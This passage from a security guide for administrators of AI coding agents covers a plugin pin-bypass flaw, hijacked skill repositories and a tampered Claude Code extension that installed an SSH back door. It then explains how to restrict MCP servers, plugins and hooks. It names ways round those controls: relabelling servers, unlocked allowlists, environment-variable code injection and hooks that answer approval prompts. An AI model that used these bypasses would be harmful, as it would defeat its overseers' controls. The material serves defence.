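| GitHub Copilot | None | No fix reported, and no sign of one in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it won't fix the program, which it is retiring |

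GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line program describes a pinned installation as unaffected when a branch moves, but Plugin4Shell breaks that assurance. Google moved consumer users of Gemini CLI to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June, but the flaw remains for people who still use Gemini CLI.

The Hacker News reported that, as of 18 September, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes, none of which describes the fix. OpenAI's list of changes does mention verifying plugin checkouts. An organisation that relies on CVE numbers or release notes to prioritise updates could easily have left Claude Code unpatched for months. The reliable check is to compare the installed version on each device with the fixed version.

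For a product without a fix, an administrator can copy approved plugins into a repository that only the organisation can change, and pin the copies. The original author, or anyone who takes over the author's account, then cannot add a misleading branch. The organisation has to protect its repository carefully and bring in new versions by hand.

### Skills whose repositories change hands

If a catalogue doesn't pin versions, the new owner of a repository can cause harm without any flaw in the agent program. AIR calls this "SkillJacking" and reports that 925 skills already in use could be hijacked through their repositories, with 134,000 agents affected. The skills' maintainers didn't have to do anything wrong, and the attacker didn't have to publish anything new or attract any users.

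Li and Gao found the same weakness in tool servers a year earlier, in listings that pointed to deleted or renamed GitHub accounts. A hijacked listing keeps its description, its place in the catalogue and any existing reputation.

AIR's figure of 925 skills that "were hijacked" is safer to read as a measure of exposure than as a count of thefts. AIR used similarly strong language about its test skill, which only collected email addresses. The figure of 134,000 agents indicates how far a takeover could have spread and does not count people who lost data.

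A commit pin works well against this kind of takeover. The new owner can't produce different code with the old hash, so an agent program that checks the code it receives against the pin will refuse to install the replacement. If the old commit is gone, the installation fails, which is inconvenient but safe. Without that check, the new owner could use Plugin4Shell to get past the pin.

### A tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace

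The attacks so far require control of the repository or account behind an item. On 29 October 2026, an attacker reached users of Anthropic's Claude Code extension without accessing any of Anthropic's systems. The item was an editor extension, which adds Claude Code to a code editor, not a desktop extension for Claude Desktop. It came from a marketplace run by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

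According to Cursor's *Security notice*, a modified copy was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor first named only version 2.1.313 and added version 2.1.312 the next day. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user never opened it. It collected the computer's name, the user's name and email address, and the names (but not the values) of environment variables, the settings where developers often keep access keys. It then tried to set up a lasting back door through SSH, the standard way to log in to another computer.

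On most machines the back door didn't work, because switching on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked. The extension still added the attacker's login key and left behind scripts that retried the connection about once a minute. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that neither removing the extension nor updating to the clean version 2.1.314 removed those scripts. Cursor published a clean-up program and advised affected users to replace any credentials the attacker could have reached from their machines.

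The extension at first appeared to come from Anthropic. The technology chief of the security company Phorion told Ars Technica that someone had published it through Anthropic's official marketplace account, but Anthropic's staff denied that the company had built or published it.

Cursor answered the question two weeks later in *An update on our recent security incident*. According to the update, the incident began when Fireworks, a supplier of AI computing, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding sessions, some of which contained other credentials. With those, the attacker got into several of Cursor's internal tools and found another credential, which gave access to the cache that holds the marketplace's copies of extensions for download. The attacker replaced the Claude Code extension there.

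The marketplace normally takes its extensions from Open VSX, an open catalogue that never had the tampered copies. Microsoft confirmed that its Visual Studio Marketplace didn't have them either, according to Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026). A reviewer could have examined Anthropic's code or the Open VSX copy that morning and found nothing wrong.

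A rule that allowed extensions by publisher would also have let the tampered copy through. Pinning version 2.1.313 would not have stopped it either, because the copy had the same version number. Checking the copy against a digest of Anthropic's own file would have exposed the substitution. A signature that only Anthropic could produce would also have exposed it, provided the editor checked the signature on the user's device.

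Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions during those 11 hours. That is an upper limit on how many users received the malware, not a count of compromised computers. Many of them may have requested the versions without doing anything, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default.

### Automatic updates and the cost of pinning

Several kinds of tool update automatically by default. These include Cursor's editor extensions and the extensions that Claude Desktop installs from Anthropic's directory, but not extension files that users received privately. A local server started through a package runner may have no update setting, but if its configuration doesn't specify a version, it can switch to a new release the next time it starts. The operator of a remote server decides when to update it, and users can't postpone the change.

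The defaults can therefore differ between two tools on the same computer, or two copies of the same tool. To know what will change without notice, an administrator has to find out how each item was installed and which agent program uses it.

Turning updates off delays security fixes. Automatic updates could deliver Anthropic's fix for the flaws Koi Security found, but a device pinned to the old version would have stayed vulnerable until somebody changed the pinned version. The risk can grow after a fix is released, because attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw.

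Pinning a reviewed version is useful only if each new version is reviewed before it replaces the old one, and that work adds up quickly. *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (2026) covers twelve security fixes that Codex received in seven weeks. In the most serious case, a repository that a user had downloaded could run code on the user's computer, and anyone who stayed on an earlier version still had the flaw. These were fixes to the agent program itself, and a typical plugin probably needs far fewer, but an organisation may have dozens of plugins and servers to follow.

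Plugin4Shell is a reason to update the agent program promptly while pinning third-party plugins. A plugin's pin protects the user only if the agent program enforces it correctly, so pinning the agent program to an old version can undermine every other pin on the device. Updating promptly does require more trust in the agent program's maker.

A possible compromise is to delay plugin updates briefly. An organisation that waited a day before accepting new versions would have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension, which Cursor removed after 11 hours. A one-day delay would not have stopped the cloned skills on skills.sh, which were already trending three weeks before Zenity noticed them. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so administrators need a way to let those through early.

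## How can administrators restrict tool servers on managed devices?

Pinning an approved server fixes its version but doesn't stop users from adding other servers. By default, users of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex can connect any tool server they choose. Administrators can restrict this through managed settings, which ordinary users can't override. The three products use similar settings but apply them differently, so a server that one blocks may load in another.

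### Four patterns and their cost to users

An administrator can allow no servers, deploy a fixed set, let users choose from an approved list, or supply servers alongside the ones users add. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* explains how to set up each pattern in Claude Code.

| Pattern | Setting in Claude Code | What users can load | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
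| No servers | managed-mcp.json with an empty list | No outside servers | All outside tools, including harmless ones |
| Fixed set | managed-mcp.json with the chosen servers | Only those servers | A request to an administrator for anything else |
| Filtered choice | allowedMcpServers, with allowManagedMcpServersOnly switched on | Any server that matches the list | Time spent finding and setting up servers, and errors when a setting differs slightly |
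| Organisation servers added to users' own | managedMcpServers | The organisation's servers and any others | No loss of choice, but no protection from the servers they add |

Blocking every server is the easiest policy to get right, because nobody has to judge individual servers. *1.1.1 (L2) Ensure 'ChatMCP' is set to 'Disabled'*, a configuration check from the security company Tenable, recommends this for the code editor VS Code because a third-party server may disclose information to whoever runs it. But the policy also blocks servers that the employer wrote, and some users may switch to an agent program that the settings don't govern.

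A fixed set of servers suits people who all need the same few tools, but in Claude Code it can remove more than an administrator expects. Once managed-mcp.json is on a device, Claude Code no longer loads servers from plugins or fetches the user's connectors from claude.ai, Anthropic's web service, even those the organisation set up there. The allowAllClaudeAiMcps setting restores the connectors, and a separate setting restores Claude in Chrome, the built-in browser tool.

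An allowlist permits servers but doesn't install them, so users still have to add approved servers themselves. Claude Code has no built-in catalogue of approved servers. Anthropic suggests publishing the list and setup commands on an internal wiki, or distributing the servers as plugins through the organisation's own marketplace.

Supplying servers through managedMcpServers is convenient but doesn't restrict tool-server use. The setting accepts only remote servers that use encrypted (https) connections, so it can't be used to run a program on a user's computer. Users can turn off a supplied server for themselves but can't edit or remove it.

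Administrators can combine these patterns by giving everyone a standard set of servers and letting people add others from the allowlist. The supplied servers don't need allowlist entries.

A weaker option is to use only a denylist, deniedMcpServers, which blocks the servers it names and permits all others. It can stop only servers that somebody has already identified as harmful, and an attacker can republish a blocked server under another name and address.

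### How the settings reach a device

Administrators put the file managed-mcp.json in a system folder that only they can change (/Library/Application Support/ClaudeCode on a Mac). Device-management tools such as Jamf and Microsoft Intune can copy the file to every computer in the organisation. Any user can read it, so it shouldn't contain passwords or access keys.

Administrators can put the settings allowedMcpServers, deniedMcpServers, allowManagedMcpServersOnly and managedMcpServers in a managed-settings.json file in the same folder, or deliver them through a macOS configuration profile or the Windows registry. Organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can instead enter them in the claude.ai admin console. Claude Code fetches console settings when it starts and checks for changes every hour.

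The console needs no device management, but it can't deliver managed-mcp.json. An administrator who has only the console can still come close to a fixed set of servers by supplying remote servers through managedMcpServers, setting an empty allowlist and turning on allowManagedMcpServersOnly. Claude Code then blocks servers that users add but still loads the supplied ones. This works only for remote servers, because managedMcpServers can't supply local ones.

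Console settings can also arrive late. If a developer signs in as Claude Code starts, the program waits up to five seconds for the settings. On any other first launch, it opens the session while the download continues, so the session runs briefly without restrictions. If the download fails and the device has no saved copy, the session normally continues without the console's policy.

An administrator can prevent Claude Code from running without current settings by turning on forceRemoteSettingsRefresh, which makes it exit if it can't fetch them. This covers the first launch only if forceRemoteSettingsRefresh is already set on the device. The drawback is that nobody can start Claude Code while Anthropic's service is unreachable.

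Anthropic considers settings on the device more secure than console settings because the operating system can stop users from changing them. But sessions in Anthropic's cloud never read a device's files, so an organisation that uses cloud sessions also needs console settings.

### When two sources disagree

An allowlist can stop working without warning when administrators set policy in several sources. By default, Claude Code takes most settings only from the highest-ranked source that contains any policy. The console ranks first, followed by the configuration profile or registry, and then the file.

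Suppose one team puts an allowlist in managed-settings.json, without the lock, and another team later uses the console to set a default model. The console is now the selected source. Because it contains no allowlist and Claude Code ignores the one in the file, users can add any server again.

The lock prevents this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code version 2.1.273 and later applies the lock if any administrator-controlled source turns it on. Claude Code then uses the allowlist from the highest-ranked such source that has one. In the example, the console has no list, so the file's list would still apply. Denylist entries from every administrator-controlled source also apply.

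If the lock is on but no administrator has set an allowlist, Claude Code normally loads every server that the denylist doesn't block. An administrator who wants to allow no servers must therefore set an empty allowlist rather than leave it unset.

### The order of checks

Before Claude Code loads a server, it makes three checks:

1. **Combine the lists.** Claude Code merges the allowlists from all levels of settings, and does the same with the denylists. If the lock is on, it keeps only the administrator's allowlist.
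2. **Check the denylist.** If the server matches any entry, Claude Code blocks it. No allowlist entry can override this.
3. **Check the allowlist.** If there is no allowlist, the server loads. Otherwise, it must match an entry.

Claude Code repeats the checks when a user reconnects a server or switches a disabled one back on.

Built-in servers, those in managedMcpServers and most of those in managed-mcp.json are exempt from the allowlist check but still subject to the denylist. A few servers that another application registers when it starts a Claude Code session are exempt from all three checks.

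Claude Code checks a managed-mcp.json server against the allowlist if its command, arguments, address or headers contain an environment variable. A user may be able to change the variable, so the server that loads could differ from the one the administrator intended.

Before version 2.1.259, every server in managed-mcp.json had to match the allowlist if there was one. Some administrators may have relied on this to block some of the servers in a shared file. Anthropic warns that most of those blocked servers start loading without notice after an upgrade. To keep them blocked, an administrator has to add them to the denylist or give each group its own file.

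### Why a user can widen the allowlist

Without the lock, a user's own settings can add to the organisation's allowlist. For example, if the organisation permits only its records server, a user can add another server to the allowlist in their personal settings file. Claude Code merges the two lists, so the other server loads.

Settings stored in a project also count, so whoever wrote the project's files could add an extra entry to the allowlist. Without the lock, an allowlist may be enough to guide cautious users, but it can't stop a determined one.

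When the lock is on, Claude Code ignores allowlists from user and project settings. It still merges denylists from every level, which is safe because a user's denylist can only block more servers. The lock's name is easy to confuse with allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly, which controls permission rules and does not affect the server allowlist.

### What an entry matches

Each entry in either list identifies servers by web address, command or name. None of these examines the server's code.

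An address entry applies to remote servers and can contain an asterisk as a wildcard. For example, `https://*.example.com/*` covers every subdomain of example.com, including any forgotten subdomain that an outsider has taken over.

A command entry applies to local servers. Claude Code checks that the command and all its arguments exactly match those in the server's configuration, in the same order. It compares only the text of the command, so an unpinned package can still change after approval. One sample policy in GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* has this problem because it allows a browser server with the label "latest".

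File paths can be just as ambiguous. If the approved command is `node server.js`, which file runs depends on the folder the command starts in. A full path to a file that only administrators can change is safer.

JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes another use of exact matching. JFrog, which sells package-management software, generates an allowlist containing the command for its own launcher. Administrators choose the permitted servers in JFrog's catalogue, and developers reach them through the launcher. Administrators don't have to rewrite the allowlist for every new server, but the list no longer shows which servers can run, so the organisation has to rely on the launcher to enforce its choices.

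A name entry matches the label that a user gives a server. Anthropic warns that such an entry "is not a security control", because a user can call any server "github". The label doesn't identify the server's operator, address or code. A user can get around a name entry in a denylist by changing the label.

Claude Code reduces this risk by ignoring names when stricter entries exist. If an allowlist contains any address entry, every remote server must match an address, and if it contains any command entry, every local server must match a command. These rules apply separately. If an allowlist contains only the name "github" and one approved command, a local server called "github" must still match the command, but a remote server called "github" can load from any address.

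An allowlist that contains only web addresses blocks all local servers, so an administrator who starts with one may break every local tool in the organisation. An allowlist that contains only commands blocks all remote servers.

### A worked policy

The following policy permits one address pattern and one command. The names are invented.

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
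    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "@example/notes-server@2.4.1"] }
  ]
}
```

Suppose that this is the organisation's only server policy, and that staff know the approved remote server as "forecast". Users then try to add five servers:

| What the user adds | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A remote server at `https://mcp.example.com/forecast` | Loads | The address matches the pattern |
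| A remote server at `https://tools.example.net/mcp`, named "forecast" | Blocked | The address doesn't match, and the name doesn't count |
| A remote server at `https://mcp.example.com:8443/forecast` | Blocked | The pattern covers only the standard port, 443 |
| The approved command with `--verbose` added | Blocked | The arguments are no longer identical |
| The approved command with different environment variables | Loads | Claude Code doesn't compare environment variables |

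The third result depends on how the administrator wrote the host name. A port is a number that distinguishes services on the same machine. If a pattern gives the full host name and no port, Claude Code accepts only the standard port. If the host name contains an asterisk, as in `https://*.example.com/*`, Claude Code accepts every port, so that pattern would have let the server on port 8443 load.

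A denylist entry for `https://staging.example.com/*` doesn't block a server on port 8443 of that host. To block the host completely, an administrator has to write `*://staging.example.com:*/*`, which covers every port and both encrypted and unencrypted connections.

Ignoring arguments would be dangerous because they can determine what a server can access, such as which folder a file server may open. But blocking the extra argument is inconvenient when the change is harmless, as it probably is here. Exact matching also requires a new entry for every update, because the version number is part of the command. During an update, an administrator can list both versions and remove the old one once everybody has switched.

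The last result is the most serious weakness. Many local servers run on Node.js, and some environment variables change which code Node.js loads at startup. A project's .mcp.json file could pair the approved command with a variable that makes Node.js also load an attacker's code. The user would still have to approve the project's server in an interactive session, but the command would look like the one the organisation recommends.

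Anthropic advises administrators who want to fix the values of a server's environment variables to define the server in managed-mcp.json. Users can then load only the organisation's servers, and can no longer choose others that the administrator's filters would allow. The other way of supplying servers, managedMcpServers, accepts only remote ones, so administrators who want to control a local server's environment variables must give up that user choice.

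### GitHub Copilot and VS Code

GitHub Copilot's current controls look much like Claude Code's. GitHub announced in August that allowedMcpServers and deniedMcpServers were generally available (*MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, 2026). These settings work in the Copilot application, Copilot's command-line program and VS Code. Administrators can put them in a private GitHub repository, from which Copilot fetches them. Since July, administrators can also deliver Copilot's managed settings through device management (GitHub, 2026).

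Each list entry matches a server by address pattern, exact command with its arguments, or name. If an organisation sets no allowlist, all servers can run unless a denylist blocks them. An empty allowlist blocks everything except Copilot's built-in servers. The denylist can't block GitHub's built-in servers.

Copilot standardises addresses before comparing them, so a user can't get past a denylist by spelling an address differently. For example, it converts the host name to lower case and decodes letters written as numeric codes. A wildcard in the host name can't extend into the rest of the address. Otherwise, a pattern meant for a company's subdomains might match an attacker's site that has the company's domain later in its address.

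Copilot is also stricter when several sources have allowlists, because a server must match every one. Suppose the device's settings permit servers A and B, and the central settings permit B and C. Copilot allows only B. Claude Code, with its lock on and otherwise default settings, would use the central list from its console and allow B and C.

Copilot doesn't need a separate lock, because users can't add to the managed allowlist. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, VS Code also checks commands and addresses again after it fills in variables. But an enterprise can let individual teams set their own lists, so an administrator has to check the team settings as well as the central ones.

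Copilot's older method lets administrators choose "Allow all" or "Registry only", which restricts users to servers in a registry that the organisation chooses. In 2025, GitHub extended this policy to the main release of VS Code, which then began blocking servers outside the registry (*MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, 2025). At that point, Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development program, showed the registry but still ran any server.

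The registry method is much weaker than an allowlist of addresses and commands. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* explains that it matches only a server's name or ID, which users can change by editing a configuration file. A user could give an unapproved server the ID of an approved one. GitHub no longer recommends the registry method for restricting access, and its *MCP server usage in your company* describes the method as a preview that is not a development priority.

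Organisations can still use a registry to help people find servers. Since version 1.145, VS Code gives the managed allowlist priority over the registry for servers that the editor manages. Such a server must be on the allowlist to run, but it doesn't have to be in the registry. Before upgrading, an organisation that uses both should check that its allowlist covers every server people need.

The registry policy also imposes no restriction if VS Code has never received it and the first attempt to fetch it fails. If a later fetch fails, the editor keeps the last policy it received until the user signs out or changes accounts. For a restriction that doesn't depend on the connection to GitHub, Microsoft recommends ChatMCP, a VS Code policy that administrators deliver through device management. It is also the setting that Tenable recommends disabling.

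### OpenAI Codex

Administrators restrict Codex through the requirements.toml file or equivalent settings in OpenAI's admin service. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that if there is a list of approved servers, both a server's name and its identity must match an entry. The identity is a command for a local server and a web address for a remote one. Codex doesn't restrict servers if there is no list, but it disables them all if the list is empty.

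If a server must match both an approved name and its approved address, an unapproved server called "forecast" won't load, because its address is wrong. An approved server also won't load if a user gives it a different name, so the organisation has to publish the exact names along with the addresses.

Codex appears to check commands less strictly than Claude Code does. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* has separate settings for a local server's command and its arguments, but the identity in the approved list includes only the command. An entry that approves the package runner npx may therefore permit any package that npx can start, as long as the user gives the server the approved name. Approving a single-purpose program, as OpenAI's example does, avoids this problem.

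Codex may fail to receive requirements from OpenAI's admin service, much as Claude Code may fail to receive its console settings. Codex first looks for a valid saved copy, then tries to download one. If both fail, it continues without those requirements. A requirements.toml file on the device still applies, so an organisation that needs the restriction from the first launch should put it there.

### How the controls compare

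The agent program or code editor enforces all these controls. The operating system may stop users from changing the settings, but it doesn't check which servers start. The table is current as of early December 2026, except for the Codex entry, which is based on OpenAI's documentation from June.

| Product and control | What it matches | Where it works | Default with no policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
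| Claude Code, managed allowlist | Address pattern, exact command and arguments, or name | Claude Code | All servers can load | Ignores environment variables, and users can widen the list unless the lock is on |
| GitHub Copilot, managed allowlist | Address pattern, exact command and arguments, or name | Copilot application, Copilot command-line program and VS Code | All servers can load | Doesn't yet cover every Copilot program |
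| GitHub Copilot, registry-only policy (preview) | Name or ID | Supported Copilot programs, including VS Code | All servers can load | Users can get past it by editing a configuration file |
| VS Code, ChatMCP device policy | MCP access in general, not particular servers | VS Code | MCP is available | Disabling MCP also removes useful servers |
| OpenAI Codex, managed requirements | Name together with command or address | Codex command-line program, application and editor extension | All servers can load | The documented identity leaves out a command's arguments |

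An organisation that uses several of these products can't copy one product's policy unchanged into the others. Claude Code and Copilot use the same names for their lists, but only Claude Code needs the lock. Claude Code ranks central settings above those from device management, while VS Code does the opposite for Copilot's settings. Claude Desktop, also made by Anthropic, has a managedMcpServers setting that uses a different format.

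Claude Code and Copilot would block the worked policy's approved command if it had an extra argument. Codex would probably let it load under the approved name, because the server identity described in its documentation doesn't include arguments.

### Testing a restriction

Users may not realise that a policy has blocked one of their servers. If someone tries to add a prohibited server to Claude Code, an error message mentions the organisation's policy. But if a new policy blocks a server that was already there, the server disappears from the list. Users may spend hours looking for a fault unless administrators tell them about the change in advance.

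Administrators can find out which servers people depend on before restricting any. Claude Code can export usage records to a monitoring system, and an optional setting adds server and tool names to those records.

For a fixed set of servers, Anthropic recommends two tests on a managed computer. The command `claude mcp list` should show only the organisation's servers, and trying to add a made-up server should fail with a message about the policy. A made-up server is enough for the test because Claude Code rejects it before contacting the address. If the user's old servers still appear, Claude Code isn't reading the file, perhaps because the file is in the wrong folder.

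In VS Code, the built-in Policy Diagnostics command shows which settings have arrived and where they came from. Microsoft warns that this doesn't prove every type of agent session enforces them the same way. It recommends trying an approved task and a harmless prohibited one in the kind of session developers use, and checking what ran instead of relying on the agent's answer.

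## How can administrators restrict plugins and desktop extensions?

A list of approved tool servers covers only the servers in a plugin, not its skills and hooks. Desktop extensions are servers, but Claude Desktop has separate settings for them. Those settings differ between the standard application, where people sign in with an Anthropic account, and the edition that an organisation runs on its own model provider.

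### The extension allowlist on Team and Enterprise plans

By default, people on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can install any desktop extension in the company's directory. An owner of the plan can turn on an allowlist and add approved extensions to it. According to Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist*, turning it on has immediate effects on every user:

- Claude Desktop deletes all the extensions they have installed, including any that the owner is about to approve.
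- They can install only extensions on the allowlist.
- They can no longer install an extension by dragging in or clicking a file.

Anthropic suggests setting up the allowlist outside working hours, because users have to reinstall approved extensions by hand. It also warns that the allowlist doesn't stop anyone from changing an extension's files after installation.

Owners can upload their own extensions, which only their organisation can use, and add them to the allowlist. To update one, an owner uploads a file with the same name and a higher version number. If the name differs, Claude Desktop treats the file as a separate extension.

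Anthropic's *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions* says some companies use custom extensions to connect Claude to internal servers while keeping control of access and logs. These extensions can use a person's existing browser sessions and company sign-in. This saves users from managing access keys, but a flawed extension could reach everything those sessions can. A reviewer therefore needs to know which internal systems the typical user is signed in to.

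### Device policies and conflicting settings

Administrators can also control extensions through device management. Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* lists three relevant keys, all true by default.

| Key | Effect of setting it to false |
|---|---|
| `isDesktopExtensionEnabled` | Turns off desktop extensions |
| `isDesktopExtensionDirectoryEnabled` | Closes the extension directory to users |
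| `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` | Stops local servers that users add themselves |

Even when the allowlist is on, a user can take the server out of a rejected extension and start it from the configuration file if the third key, `isLocalDevMcpEnabled`, stays true. Extensions can still run local servers when this key is false.

A fourth key, `isDesktopExtensionSignatureRequired`, rejects extensions that lack a trusted publisher's signature, but it is false by default. Anthropic includes it in the settings reference for the own-provider edition but not in the current list for the standard application, so administrators of the standard application should test it before relying on it. Guides from 2025 use older names such as `isDxtEnabled` and `isDxtSignatureRequired`, which may still appear in old device profiles.

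On the Enterprise plan, owners can set several of these controls in Claude's organisation settings without device management, a feature that is in beta. If a device policy sets the same control, the device policy applies, even when it is less strict. For example, if an owner blocks all extensions in the organisation settings during a security incident, extensions will still work on any laptop whose device profile sets `isDesktopExtensionEnabled` to true.

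| Device policy | Setting in the application | Result on that device |
|---|---|---|
| `isDesktopExtensionEnabled` is false | Allowlist with approved extensions | No extensions work |
| `isDesktopExtensionDirectoryEnabled` is false | Allowlist with approved extensions | The allowlist can't supply the approved extensions |
| Neither key is false | Allowlist with approved extensions | Users can install only approved extensions |
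| `isDesktopExtensionEnabled` is true | "Block all desktop extensions" | Extensions keep working |

The organisation settings are tied to the user's account, so they don't apply when someone signs in with a personal account. An administrator can prevent this with the device policy `forceLoginOrgUUID`, which restricts sign-in to accounts from the organisations listed in it.

### Different defaults with an organisation's own model provider

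Some organisations get Claude through a cloud provider or their own gateway. Their edition of Claude Desktop uses many of the same key names, but the defaults and effects differ.

| | Standard Claude Desktop | Claude Desktop on an organisation's own provider |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop extensions | On | Off |
| Installing extension files | Users can, unless the allowlist is on | Users can't |
| Local servers that users add | On | On |
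| Effect of setting `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` to false | Extensions can still run servers | Also stops servers in extensions and marketplace plugins |

In the own-provider edition, turning desktop extensions on only loads those already installed. Organisations mostly distribute tools as managed servers or plugins instead.

Administrators can set a lock on each tool of a managed server. "Allow" normally lets the tool run without a prompt, "ask" requires approval for every call, and "blocked" removes the tool from the session. A mail server could have this policy:

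```json
"toolPolicy": {
  "*": "blocked",
  "search_mail": "allow",
  "save_draft": "allow"
}
```

The asterisk blocks every tool that the policy doesn't name, including any that the server's operator adds later. A policy like this would have stopped the leak in the garden party example, but it doesn't detect a change in what an allowed tool does.

"Ask" doesn't guarantee that the user makes the decision, because a plugin's hook can answer the approval prompt for them. Locks on a marketplace plugin's own server work differently because a general block overrides any "allow", so an administrator can't block everything and then permit a few tools. Anthropic lets administrators replace the plugin's server with a managed one that has the same name or address.

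Users of this edition can add their own plugins, skills and local servers unless an administrator turns those options off, though none of the switches removes everything.

| Setting | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| `userPluginMarketplacesEnabled` is false | Marketplaces that the organisation didn't add, and their plugins | Claude Code in a terminal |
| `userPluginUploadsEnabled` is false | New plugin uploads | Plugins that users uploaded earlier |
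| `skillCreationEnabled` is false | Creating or uploading skills in the application | Existing skills, and skill files added outside the application |
| `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` is false | Users' local servers, and those in extensions and marketplace plugins | Hooks, and local servers that administrators supply |
| `allowedPluginMcpServers` is an empty list | All servers in marketplace and user-added plugins | Managed servers |

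The two plugin switches apply only while the application uses the organisation's provider. If users can sign in to Claude.ai instead, they can bypass both switches. Setting `deploymentMode` to "3p" removes that option.

### Building a private marketplace

A private marketplace lets an organisation offer reviewed plugins without sending users to a public catalogue. On standard Team and Enterprise plans, owners can create one in Claude's organisation settings. Its plugins appear in chat, Claude Code and Cowork, the part of Claude for delegating longer tasks.

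In the own-provider edition, administrators host the marketplace themselves and register it through `allowedPluginMarketplaces`, a key that Anthropic added on 30 June 2026. With a Git repository, the process is as follows:

1. **Write the catalogue.** The file `.claude-plugin/marketplace.json` gives the marketplace's name, its owner and a list of plugins.
2. **Add the plugin files.** They go in the same repository, and each catalogue entry gives the path to its plugin. Claude Desktop skips plugins stored in other repositories.
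3. **Test it.** The command `claude plugin validate` finds mistakes in the format, such as missing fields, but it isn't a security check. Installing each plugin on a test computer finds other problems, such as a path to a folder that doesn't exist.
4. **Pin the reviewed version.** Once a reviewer has approved the repository, the administrator copies the full hash of the approved commit into the device policy.
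5. **Choose how plugins install.** "Available" leaves the choice to users. "Auto_install" installs every plugin but lets users remove them. "Required" also prevents removal.
6. **Publish updates.** After reviewing a new commit, the administrator replaces the old hash in the policy and sends the policy to devices again.

A catalogue with one plugin could look like this. The names are invented.

```json
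{
  "name": "example-office",
  "owner": { "name": "Example IT" },
  "plugins": [
    {
      "name": "contract-checklist",
      "source": "./plugins/contract-checklist",
      "description": "Steps for checking a supplier contract"
    }
  ]
}
```

The matching entry in the device policy names the repository and the pin:

```json
[
  {
    "source": "github",
    "repo": "example-org/office-plugins",
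    "ref": "0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
    "credentialKind": "userGit",
    "installationPreference": "required"
  }
]
```

With `userGit`, Claude Desktop downloads the repository using the user's existing Git sign-in. Office computers often have neither Git nor such a sign-in, so Claude Desktop can also read a catalogue from an ordinary web server. In that case, each plugin is a ZIP archive on the same server, and the catalogue records the archive's digest. The device policy records the catalogue's own digest in the `manifestSha256` field.

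The single digest in the policy locks the contents of every plugin, because it covers the catalogue, which lists a digest for each plugin archive. If someone replaces an archive, it no longer matches its digest in the catalogue. If they also change the catalogue, it no longer matches the digest in the policy. When any archive fails its check, Claude Desktop installs nothing from that download.

### Why automatic installation needs a pin

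Claude Desktop does not automatically install plugins from a branch or tag; the source must be pinned. Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* explains that pinning makes the content on every device predictable and auditable.

The rule also limits the damage from a stolen account. Claude Desktop checks marketplaces about every ten minutes, so without a pin, an attacker who could change the repository might reach the whole organisation within hours. A pin would also force the attacker to change the device policy, which a different team may control. It protects devices only if the program checks what it downloaded, as Plugin4Shell showed.

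When users install plugins themselves, a pin is optional. A marketplace that follows a branch is easier to maintain, because an update needs no policy change, but updates can reach users without review.

The one exception is a marketplace hosted on the organisation's model gateway or configuration server. Its catalogue can mark plugins for automatic installation without a pin in the device policy. Anthropic allows this because those servers already handle the organisation's settings and credentials. Each archive still needs a digest, but the digest is in a catalogue on the same server, so an attacker who takes over the server could replace both the archive and its digest.

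### Plugins in a system folder

On computers that can't reach a Git server or an internal web server, administrators can instead copy plugins into a system folder, which is `/Library/Application Support/Claude/org-plugins/` on a Mac and `C:\Program Files\Claude\org-plugins\` on Windows. Linux has no equivalent folder.

Claude Desktop trusts whatever is in this folder, so only administrators should be able to change it. Local servers in these plugins start even when `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` is false, so administrators can use the folder to supply a few approved local servers while blocking all others. The main drawback for developers is that coding sessions don't load these plugins' skills or hooks.

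### Marketplace limits in Claude Code

Claude Code has its own marketplace allowlist, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, which administrators set in its managed settings. According to MPT Solutions' *Your Claude Plugin Marketplace Needs More Than a Git Repo*, an empty list blocks all third-party marketplaces. A list can also contain a pattern that permits every repository on a given host. This suits a company with its own Git server, but anyone who can create a repository there can then create a permitted marketplace.

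The allowlist doesn't install anything. A second key, `extraKnownMarketplaces`, registers a marketplace on each computer, and a third, `enabledPlugins`, turns on particular plugins. A template from the software company Atlan uses all three to deploy its own plugin. The plugin records prompts and tool data by default, and Atlan advises customers to decide whether they accept this. An organisation that runs a private marketplace should apply the same scrutiny to plugins from suppliers it already trusts.

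Anthropic lists the settings that apply from every administrator-controlled source, and `strictKnownMarketplaces` isn't among them. A marketplace list in a lower-ranked source can therefore stop working without warning, as an unlocked server allowlist can, so the safe place for the list is the highest-ranked source in use.

Claude Desktop runs its coding sessions on Claude Code, so the restrictions set for each can conflict. By default, Claude Code ignores Claude Desktop's restrictions if the device has managed settings for Claude Code. Setting `parentSettingsBehavior` to "merge" keeps the restrictions from both, although a marketplace allowlist in Claude Code's settings still replaces the one from Claude Desktop.

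### Controlling hooks

Administrators can restrict hooks in Claude Code with two managed settings. `disableAllHooks` turns off all hooks. `allowManagedHooksOnly` allows only hooks defined in the managed settings and hooks from plugins that those settings install and enable.

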